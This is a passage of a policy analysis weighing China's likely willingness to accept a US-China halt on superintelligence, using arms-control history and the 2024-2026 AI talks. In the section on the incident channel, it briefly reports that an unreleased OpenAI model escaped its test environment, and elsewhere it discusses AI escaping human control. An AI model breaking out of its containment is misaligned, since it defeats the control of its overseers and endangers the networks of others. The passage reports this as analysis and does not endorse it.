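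American officials allege that China broke its moratorium on nuclear testing in June 2020 with an explosion equivalent to 10 tons of conventional explosive, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If so, the blast was about 1,500 times smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, but it would still violate a treaty that bans nuclear explosions of any size. Beijing maintains that it has always kept the moratorium. The two governments have discussed the charge quietly this year without settling it. In October, an American official argued that the treaty's monitoring system cannot detect the smallest tests. An AI agreement could produce similar disputes if it banned activities too small for inspectors to detect reliably, such as research by a few people.

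### Chemical inspectors and missile promises

China's membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence against the claim that it would never let foreign inspectors in. China signed the convention the day it opened for signature in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. According to the Chinese government white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), it had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, more than any other member. Of these, 508 were at civilian factories, which is relevant to AI because most of the data centres under a halt or Plan A would also belong to private companies with commercial secrets.

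However, the chemical inspectors work for an international organisation that treats all members alike, whereas the proposed AI deals would rely heavily on American inspectors and intelligence. China's security also never depended on chemical weapons. During the test ban negotiations, when its nuclear forces were at stake, China wanted stricter rules for starting an inspection because it feared that powerful countries would use inspections to spy. It also asked for the international monitoring system to have its own satellites, so that countries without good ones would not depend on those that had them. The United States called this unnecessarily expensive, and the proposal failed. China would probably want a strong international inspectorate in an AI agreement as well.

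China has a worse record on its export promises. Gill and Medeiros report that China pledged in 1988 to stop selling Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran, then gave Iran the technology and help to make its own version. In the early 1990s, China promised to follow international rules on missile exports, but it accepted only the original 1987 version, without the annex that listed the controlled components. Chinese companies went on selling Iran equipment for building and testing missiles. Gill and Medeiros concluded that these companies were not technically breaking China's commitments.

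The United States had more success in stopping China's nuclear exports to Iran. Before a summit in 1997, China cancelled the sale of two power reactors and a plant that could have helped Iran to enrich uranium, and it promised in writing to provide no new nuclear assistance. The United States had threatened sanctions and offered to put the long-delayed nuclear cooperation agreement into effect. Even then, a Chinese official suggested that Beijing had kept the option of resuming the trade. All this evidence dates from 2000 or earlier, and China has tightened its export controls since.

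McGuire calls China's record of keeping its arms control commitments poor. The missile sales support this, as would the 2020 explosion if it happened, but the chemical inspections do not. China has apparently complied better with treaties that have precise rules, inspectors and equal obligations than with private promises to Washington about trade with other countries. This suggests that China would be more likely to keep to a numerical cap on training that inspectors check than to a general promise not to do research towards superintelligence. Its companies would look for gaps in the definition, much as its missile exporters did.

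### Refusing to limit warheads

China has never negotiated limits on the number of its nuclear weapons. According to a Chinese article published in translation by CSIS, a Washington think tank, President Trump suggested three-way arms control with China and Russia to a visiting Chinese vice premier in April 2019. His administration later made China's participation a condition for extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. China refused because its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. The article predicted that China would find it hard to avoid some form of arms control as its military power grew.

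Chinese officials usually say that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first, but they have changed how much they ask for. In the early 1980s, according to Gill and Medeiros, they said China would consider joining talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals. By 1988 they wanted "drastic" or "substantial" reductions. The American and Russian stockpiles have since fallen by more than 80%, yet Beijing was still asking for drastic cuts in its November 2025 white paper, though the two countries still have several times as many warheads as China. A negotiator offering China parity in AI should get a precise definition of parity in writing, or Beijing may decide later that the gap is still too large.

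China's smaller arsenal also gave it a reason for secrecy. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* explains that China long relied on "quantitative ambiguity", which meant hiding how many missiles it had so that an enemy could not be sure of destroying them all. The same logic could apply to AI, because a list of China's data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage or bomb them as well as American inspectors.

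Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. China had reduced its cooperation on arms control over Taiwan before. In the late 1990s it stopped reporting its weapons exports to a UN register because the United States had listed its sales to Taiwan there. In April 2001 it warned that further sales could damage cooperation against the spread of weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment (2001) reported. China might therefore suspend inspections under an AI agreement during a dispute over Taiwan, even if it was satisfied with the agreement.

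China's position may have softened slightly in November 2026, when Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen. They agreed to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the meeting left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. By common estimates the United States has about 3,700 warheads and China about 600, so such a deal would reduce the American advantage from about 6:1 to under 3:1.

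If Trump described the offer accurately, that would be a remarkable change, because China would be stating what it wants in return for accepting a limit short of equality. But no Chinese official has confirmed the offer. The three leaders set no limits or timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A month earlier, The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) had described Beijing as unwilling to discuss disarmament at all.

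### Why China sometimes agreed

| Offer | What the weaker country would have accepted | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No Soviet bomb, while America kept its own at first | Refused; tested in 1949 |
| Washington treaty, 1922 | 60% of American battleship tonnage for Japan | Accepted; left at the end of 1936 |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | No Chinese tests above ground | Refused; tested in 1964 |
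| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | China keeps its bombs but endorses two classes of country | Refused until 1992 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The same ban and inspections for all | Accepted |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | No more tests, after 45 by China and 1,050 by America | Signed but not ratified |
| Three-way nuclear talks, since 2019 | Possible limits on a much smaller arsenal | Refused |

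On the simplest reading of these cases, weaker countries refuse limits that would deny them a capability they consider essential, and may accept limits once they have it. China rejected a test ban before its first bomb and accepted one after 45 tests. It also accepted a ban on chemical weapons, which were weapons it could do without. Japan fits this pattern less well, because it accepted a smaller navy than its planners thought it needed. China's delay in joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fit at all, since it already had nuclear weapons and the treaty would have let it keep them.

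McGuire writes that leading Chinese military thinkers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese scholars describe similar suspicions. Jiang (2026), in an article on Fudan University's website, argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped dominant powers keep their strategic advantages. Wu writes that China learned from the test bans to expect the superpowers to restrict a technology once they had tested it enough themselves. A cap on AI training introduced just after American laboratories had built the best models would look very similar.

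McGuire also argues that Chinese leaders lack the sense of shared responsibility that American and Soviet leaders gained from the Cuban missile crisis, because China never had such a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in October 1962, and within a year they had agreed on a hotline and the Limited Test Ban. The crisis probably helped bring about those agreements, although test ban negotiations had begun in 1958.

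China has had nuclear crises of its own. Wu lists American threats during the Korean War and two confrontations over Taiwan in the 1950s, and a Soviet threat during a border conflict in 1969. Each time, the threat came from a much stronger power, and Chinese leaders concluded that they needed better weapons. They did not conclude from any of these crises that they shared a danger with their rival, which partly supports McGuire. This history also gives reason to doubt that an AI accident would make China readier for a deal, because if an American system caused the damage, China might decide that it needed a stronger system of its own.

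Gallagher reads the record more favourably. She thinks China values arms control but puts more weight on declarations of intent and rules of behaviour, while the United States wants numerical limits and detailed inspections. She argues that China agreed to treaties when its leaders believed the stronger powers were restraining themselves, as they seemed to be in the early 1990s, and not because it had matched the United States in some capability.

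If capability matters most, China will sign an AI deal after it has models it considers good enough. If American restraint matters most, it will sign after the United States has accepted limits of its own. The 1990s don't show which explanation is right, because China had a working deterrent by then and the superpowers were also cutting their arsenals. Between 2015 and 2025, China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads to 600 while American restraint weakened. China still refused limits, which slightly favours Gallagher's explanation.

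But Wu shows how the two explanations may fit together. Chinese planners still worry that their arsenal would not survive a first strike, because the United States keeps improving its missile defences and the weapons that could destroy Chinese missiles on the ground. How much capability China needs therefore depends on what the United States is building. If Beijing thinks about AI in the same way, no fixed level of capability will satisfy it while American models keep improving, though it might accept one if both countries stopped there.

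Wu does not expect China to accept limits on its arsenal soon. He thinks it could begin with measures such as notifying others of missile launches, once it is confident that its forces would survive an attack. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) finds hints of this in the 2025 white paper, but notes that Beijing insists on deciding for itself what to disclose. The United States and China have agreed on few such measures in recent years, apart from the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Even many more of them would fall well short of what a halt requires.

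### China's reasons to doubt American promises

In June 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles since 1972. China was not a party, but it had benefited, because a good missile defence is most useful against a country with few missiles. The withdrawal came less than three years after the Senate rejected the test ban that China had made real sacrifices to sign. Gallagher writes that China learned from these events that American democracy made the United States a less reliable partner, since Congress could block a treaty and a new president could abandon one.

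The Iran nuclear deal is a more direct precedent because China helped to negotiate it and signed it. Under the 2015 agreement Iran, the weaker party, limited its nuclear work and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump took the United States out in May 2018 and the sanctions returned, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. In a defence white paper the following year, Beijing remarked drily that the issue had "taken an unexpected turn", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *New White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* (2019).

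In August 2019 the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which had banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Washington had a better case for this withdrawal, because Russia had deployed a missile that broke the treaty. But American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles in large numbers. The United States has since placed such missiles in Asia, and Beijing objects to them in its 2025 white paper.

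New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Russia shares the blame because it suspended its participation in 2023. In the *People's Daily* article *Who is undermining guardrails of nuclear arms control?*, Huan nevertheless accused the United States of shifting responsibility to China.

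The lifetimes of these agreements give a crude estimate of *b*, the chance in the payoff model that a deal breaks. The missile defence treaty lasted about 30 years, the INF Treaty 31 and New START 15, while the United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three. That makes four endings in about 79 years, or 5% a year, which implies a 40% chance of a break within ten years and 65% within 20. With the original payoffs and a 20% chance of winning the race, a parity deal would be worth about 28 to China if it had to last ten years and 20.5 if it had to last 20, compared with 25.2 for racing. In this model, the American record would put China off a 20-year deal but not a ten-year one.

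This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because it includes only agreements that ended and so leaves out the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States is still in. But no earlier treaty required the United States to give up a possible decisive advantage, so the estimate may also be too optimistic.

China could reduce the risk by asking for the deal to be a treaty approved by the Senate. The three treaties on this list that the Senate approved each lasted at least 15 years. The Iran deal never went to the Senate. But approval takes a two-thirds majority, and the test ban fell far short of that.

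China would also need a different exit clause. The missile defence and INF treaties each let a party leave after six months' notice, which was reasonable for weapons that took years to design and build. In AI, six months is most of China's current lag behind the US. An American government could give notice, prepare its data centres during those six months, and then resume the race without breaking the treaty.

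### Why superintelligence may be different

A country can be far behind in nuclear weapons and still be fairly safe, because a few bombs that survive an attack can destroy the attacker's cities. That helped China accept a test ban in 1996 that heavily favoured the United States. A country that is behind in superintelligence might not be safe, because the first to build it might gain a decisive advantage. If so, China's acceptance of the test ban would be a poor guide to what it would accept in AI. Japan's acceptance of a smaller navy would be a poor guide too, since a navy 60% as large could still defend Japan's own waters.

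Nuclear weapons also stay under their owner's control unless somebody steals them or fires them by mistake. When Stalin and Mao refused early limits, they could expect a bomb of their own to make them safer. A Chinese leader who thought superintelligence might escape human control could not expect the same from building it, and so would have a reason to stop that Stalin and Mao lacked. The historical cases may therefore make China look less willing to accept limits than it would be if its leaders believed in that danger.

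Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because a germ can infect the people who made it. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the work continued for another decade. Soviet leaders apparently thought they could manage the danger, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch them. Chinese or American leaders could make the same misjudgement about AI, particularly if early accidents were small.

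AI is also advancing much faster than China has moved on arms control. China took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stopped testing nuclear weapons only 32 years after its first bomb, while some researchers expect superintelligence within a few years. Governments can move faster when they want to. The Washington naval conference opened in November 1921 and produced its treaty in under three months. The countries involved could count one another's battleships, and all were anxious to stop paying for more.

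## What the US-China AI talks have produced since 2024

The United States and China have moved much more slowly on AI than the naval powers did in 1921. Their officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024. By the end of November 2026, the two governments had agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and that the two sides should have a regular official dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents. None of these agreements limits how capable either country's AI may become. What we can infer about Beijing from them depends largely on what Washington asked for.

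### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco. The United States sent senior security officials and technical experts, who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. China sent political officials who refused to discuss AI safety unless Washington lifted its export controls on advanced chips, according to people familiar with the talks, cited in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026).

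Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, gives a milder account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, saying that the two sides "expected to have different conversations". Singer also indicates that Washington turned down a trade of chips for safety commitments in 2024. If so, each government refused what the other wanted from the talks. Singer thinks Washington should turn down such a trade again.

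Both accounts reflect the American view of the meeting. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives a Chinese view, calling the talks "in-depth, professional, and constructive". It lists AI risks among the topics, along with each side's other "concerns", which presumably included chips. The American and Chinese accounts are compatible if the Chinese officials spoke about risk in general terms but refused the technical discussion the Americans wanted.

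In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again, in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China agreed to this while the export controls were still in force, so it does not always demand chips in return for cooperation on AI. But the promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war and neither had to let the other check its command systems. The promise also restricts only one use of AI, so a laboratory could build superintelligence without breaking it.

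A second round of official talks never reached the agenda after President Trump took office in January 2025, according to Fudan University. The lack of a second round is therefore poor evidence that China was unwilling to talk, since the new US administration had not arranged a meeting for China to refuse.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 to "work together" on AI. The subject became more urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from the public. Chinese state media remarked on its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities". In May 2026 Trump travelled to Beijing for a summit, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years.

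American officials described more than China confirmed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington on AI and trade, said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch official talks on AI. In the passages that Fudan University quotes, the ministry mentioned neither a protocol nor guardrails.

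Bessent's protocol would have restrained criminals, not governments, as Fudan University points out. That made it easier for both sides to accept, but it had little bearing on superintelligence, which only a state or a rich company could build. China would still have had to give something up if it took the protocol's aim seriously, because anyone, including a terrorist, can download the open-weight models Chinese companies release.

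Bessent, the chief American negotiator, also said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would build "U.S. values" into its models and spread them around the world. In April he had told the Wall Street Journal that if America did not win in AI, "it's game over". Chinese officials who suspected that Washington wanted talks to protect its lead could cite these remarks as evidence.

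Chips came up again in Beijing, though it is unclear how much. Trump first told reporters that the subject "didn't come up" and then that it "did come up". During the summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or some 750,000 in all. China later held up most of these imports, so the offer probably did not persuade it to agree to talks. Fudan University nevertheless calls chips the most practical test of whether each side is sincere about the dialogue.

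### The reported suggestion of a pause

Less than a week before the Beijing summit, *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* reported that Chinese diplomats had "floated the idea of 'pausing' AI development". An official Chinese proposal to pause would be the best evidence yet that Beijing might accept a halt. But the article does not name the diplomats or give a date, place or audience for the remark.

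The context suggests it was not an offer to Washington. The sentence comes in a passage about China's campaign for a UN body on AI and for global standards to keep humans in control. The Chinese plan also calls on Western countries to share AI equipment with poor ones. American officials prefer to deal with China directly, partly because the two countries together hold about 90% of the world's frontier computing power. Any pause the diplomats had in mind was therefore probably a global one, under rules that Washington opposed.

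The report may loosely describe something milder, such as UN ambassador Zhang Jun's 2023 remark about keeping a "stop button" for emergencies. It may also come from an event at the US Capitol in late April 2026, where Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. Neither man is a diplomat, but Beijing would probably not want an adviser speaking to Americans on a sensitive subject to raise an idea it considered unacceptable.

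China's written summaries of the Washington and Shenzhen summits later that year do not mention a pause. An undated remark by unnamed diplomats should therefore count for little until somebody identifies them or American negotiators ask their Chinese counterparts whether they meant it.

### Conditions for talks, and the calls for pacing

By July the two governments were planning to discuss AI in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The talks would be their first official dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The United States planned to ask for cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks by AI. It also suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks, according to a Reuters report quoted in the Center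 for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

In a post around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV listed what observers took to be China's conditions. It said negotiators should first separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". It also said the United States should prove that any rules would bind its own companies by investigating firms such as Anthropic, publishing the rules they follow and letting outsiders audit them.

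The Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, thinks the United States had largely met the demand about its own companies. The federal government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. But the federal government kept its rules for releasing models secret, which does not satisfy a demand for published rules. The Illinois law is also not a national commitment.

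The think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal that the two countries jointly test AI for seriously harmful capabilities, with "possible regulation" to follow. This goes further than anything the two governments have agreed to since, because regulating a capability could mean limiting it. However, the proposal does not specify which capabilities, and "possible regulation" does not commit China to regulating any of them.

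Meanwhile, pressure for a slowdown was growing in the American AI industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading companies had signed an open letter urging Washington to support international efforts to pace automated AI development. On 8 September, Bessent dismissed a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Four days later, Amodei published his proposal for a speed limit. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for stricter regulation of frontier AI.

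Neither government welcomed these calls. Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese officials and state media suspected that Americans were spreading fear to keep China behind, although the Foreign Ministry did not rule out limits.

Trump and China seem to have been thinking of different slowdowns when each complained that a slowdown would leave the other country ahead. Trump's complaint makes sense if only American companies slow down, while China's makes sense if both countries slow down but the United States keeps its lead and its chip controls. Neither complaint applies well to a parity deal.

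Bessent may have been right that China would not pause, but he gave no sign that he had asked. After his remark, the Center for American Progress still urged the American delegation to "outright ask" whether China was open to pacing.

### The Washington summit of September 2026

The September discussions on AI took place during trade talks the weekend before the summit. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, described them as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Diplomats often use "candid" to mean that the two sides disagreed. Stan reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. When Xi met Trump on 24 September, he said the two countries could continue their dialogue and together guard against the "misuse or malicious use of AI", a goal close to Bessent's in May.

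The two governments announced the regular dialogue and the incident channel after the summit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists both under item seven of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The ministry also announced that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other. If an unreleased American model escaped from its test environment, as an OpenAI model did in July, a warning could help China defend its networks but could also reveal how capable the model was. Each government would therefore have a reason to interpret its reporting duty narrowly.

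The channel could still help with a later deal on superintelligence. Inspectors would sometimes find unexplained chips or mismatched records, and officials who already knew whom to call might settle such cases before either side suspected a breakout. But the Center for American Progress acknowledges that the United States and China have a mixed record of using their existing hotlines.

The think tank had hoped the September talks would produce a hotline, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a joint declaration that safety research should be public, and a presidential statement about loss of control. The governments agreed to set up the hotline and to keep meeting, but to discuss AI's "risks and benefits", not a slower pace. The other three proposals do not appear in China's list or in the AI passage of the White House statement. CBS News reported no major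 breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts saw value in working groups that might stop disputes from escalating.

At this stage, the United States was publicly limiting the dialogue more than China was. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and Stan notes that Washington had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. China called talks with the United States an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). However, China could take this warmer tone because the dialogue did not require it to make any concessions.

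### The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). However, Trump uses that term for all kinds of AI.

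On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A two-country agreement on guardrails would not strictly contradict that position. But a halt would eventually have to bind every country able to build superintelligence, so Trump could not support one if he meant his statement literally.

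The next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement. He told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also described a narrower rule, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

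Bessent said that this agreement had nothing to do with competition. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the H200 would remain the best Nvidia chip China could buy. The two countries did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). BigGo Finance reports that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

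In Geneva, China reportedly refused to discuss safety until the controls were lifted, but in 2026 it accepted a dialogue and a communication channel while the controls on the best chips remained. Perhaps it had come to take AI's dangers more seriously. It may also have given up nothing, because the Americans in Geneva wanted a technical discussion of extreme risks, while the 2026 agreements provided only for an exchange of views and a way to communicate.

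It is unclear whether the exchange both governments promised for November took place. China's summary of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it. The September statements did not say who should take part or what an "exchange" had to involve, so either government could claim that the presidents' conversation counted as the exchange.

The dialogue is vulnerable to disputes over Taiwan, as the nuclear talks were. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" on the island and avoid major disruptions to relations. China broke off climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

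### Where the American and Chinese accounts differ

The American claims about November in this table come from remarks to reporters, whereas the other entries come from official statements and summaries.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue, September | "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
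| Channel for incidents, September | Both countries agreed to set one up | The same |
| New name for AI, September | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |
| Guardrails, November | Trump said both leaders wanted some | No mention |
| Military decisions, November | Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general, November | Bessent spoke only of military decisions | Xi urged both countries to ensure it |

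The American and Chinese versions of the September passages on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, so negotiators had probably settled the language together. The White House had announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", but a day later the official English text from China's Foreign Ministry used "AI" throughout instead, even in the name of the dialogue. Xi may have agreed to the term politely in conversation, or the White House may have exaggerated. Either way, an American announcement is not enough to establish what China has accepted.

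That is a reason for caution about the military agreement. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's request rather than a joint agreement, though it does record a joint decision to draw up an action plan for relations in general.

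Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a specific promise about war. Or the presidents may have made the promise in private, and Beijing may have left it out of a short summary. A Chinese university readily describes the Lima agreement as a commitment by both presidents, which slightly favours the idea that Bessent exaggerated this one. But Beijing could leave a promise out of its summary without denying it. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

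For a deal on superintelligence, the uncertainty about the pledge may matter more than the pledge itself. A ban on autonomous attacks would not restrict which models laboratories could train. The US and China cannot publish the same account of a simple promise, and they would find it much harder to agree on computing thresholds, exceptions and inspections. Such a deal would need a single signed text, which the two governments have not yet produced on AI.

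### What small offers can reveal

In May 2026 *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* described three levels of possible cooperation. The United States and China could talk about how they manage risk, adopt common safety tests but keep the results to themselves, or share the results under a formal agreement, probably with inspections or an international body that monitored data centres. By the end of November their published agreements went no further than talks, apart from the new incident channel. A halt would go beyond all three levels, because it would require both countries to stop dangerous work as well as measure it.

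The slow progress does not show that China would refuse a halt, because no public account of these meetings appears to mention the US offering one. Biden's officials wanted to discuss extreme risks. Trump's officials asked for action against criminals, a channel for incidents and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions. In September the chief American negotiator publicly ruled out a pause. The only clear Chinese refusal reported from the talks was in Geneva, where China refused to have a discussion, not to accept a limit.

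But China could have proposed a halt itself. If its leaders thought they were losing a race that might end in disaster, they had good reason to ask the United States to stop, and asking would have been far easier than slowing their own laboratories. In the known record of the talks, they instead asked for chips and for rules that bound American companies. This is some evidence that they are not eager for a halt, but it is not strong, because Trump was calling the danger a hoax and a country that asks its rival to stop may look as if it expects to lose.

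The agreements so far should barely change anyone's estimate of whether China would accept a halt. Suppose the chance that it would accept one on reasonable terms is 20%, and that 95% of governments willing to accept a halt would agree to a dialogue and a hotline, as would 85% of unwilling governments. By Bayes' rule, China's agreement to both then raises the chance only to 22%.

Washington would learn more from a harder request. Building on China's suggestion of joint testing, it could propose that both countries test their best unreleased models for dangerous capabilities and share the results. This would expose secrets on both sides, so an unwilling government would be more likely to refuse. If 60% of willing governments and 15% of unwilling ones would accept, a yes from China would raise the estimated chance that it is willing from 20% to 50%, and a no would lower it to about 11%. These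 percentages are guesses. Washington could make the request before deciding whether it wanted a halt.

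## What experts report and forecast

Neither government has publicly proposed a halt to the other, so outsiders judge Beijing's willingness largely from private conversations. American researchers, former officials and journalists often meet Chinese advisers and scientists at conferences and in unofficial dialogues, where nobody has the authority to make an agreement. Visitors to China in 2026 reported hearing worry about AI accidents and resentment of American chip controls. None of the accounts below describes a Chinese official accepting or refusing a halt.

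### Conversations in China

In late April 2026, three Americans, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they describe speaking at two forums and meeting privately with researchers, officials and industry representatives. They concluded that there was a basis for a structured dialogue between the United States and China, but they had gone to China to argue for cooperation on this danger, so they had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

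Mark Beall, one of the three, gave a blunter account two weeks later in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion article on the conservative website Townhall. Beall runs the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, and used to direct AI strategy at the Pentagon. He recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

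The reply suggests that this person saw arms control as something a stronger country uses against a weaker one. This matches McGuire's description of Chinese military thinkers. But Beall doesn't identify the speaker, who could have been an official, a Party adviser or a scholar. The conversation was also about coordination in general, not a halt.

Beall says that his Chinese counterparts all raised the same complaints in the same order: export controls, limits on renting computing power remotely, and the blacklisting of Chinese companies. They then asked to shift the conversation from competition to "managed risk". They had probably all heard the same official line, so a dozen such meetings may be little better evidence than one. The request to discuss managed risk could come from fear of AI or from a wish to have the controls loosened. Beall wants Washington to tighten the controls and cooperate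 with China only on the risks of weaponised and runaway AI. He doesn't report asking what China would want in return for stopping work on superintelligence.

Will Knight, a senior writer at the technology magazine WIRED, visited laboratories and an AI conference in Beijing in June. He said on WIRED's podcast that the researchers he met shared Americans' fears about hackers misusing AI and AI agents getting out of control. Many hoped for some agreement between the two governments. His examples were modest, such as a line of communication for saying "This is a mistake" when one country's AI attacks the other's systems. Knight's impression was that people worried more about a financial crash or a hacking spree than about AI taking over.

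The best-known line from Knight's reporting, that AI doesn't need a "Chernobyl moment", came from Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, not from a Chinese researcher. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) quoted it and also reported DeepSeek's plan to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI. China evidently has both worried researchers and fast-growing laboratories, as does the United States.

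Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July. He paid for the trip himself, though Anthropic sponsors the podcast. He promised not to name anyone he met. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he says he asked a professor who had published extensively on AI safety about *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario of a disastrous US-China race. The professor called it "too political". If other Chinese scientists agree, they may study loss of control as a technical problem but avoid discussing what governments should do about it. Foreigners would then hear little about a treaty even from scientists who wanted one.

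Labenz disputes the claim that China would never slow down. His best evidence is that for about six months in 2023, the government stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots while it wrote standards for them. Beijing is therefore willing to delay its own industry, though it delayed products and not research. But Labenz also found that Chinese companies that promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish plans for managing extreme risks never did so. He guesses that they regard setting standards as the government's job. If he is right, a deal would need to be backed by Chinese law, not just companies' promises.

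In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, Labenz says nobody he met described AI as a race, although people saw the chip controls as an attempt to keep China down. One man told him, "There could be war. I'm really worried about that."

### Who talks to foreigners

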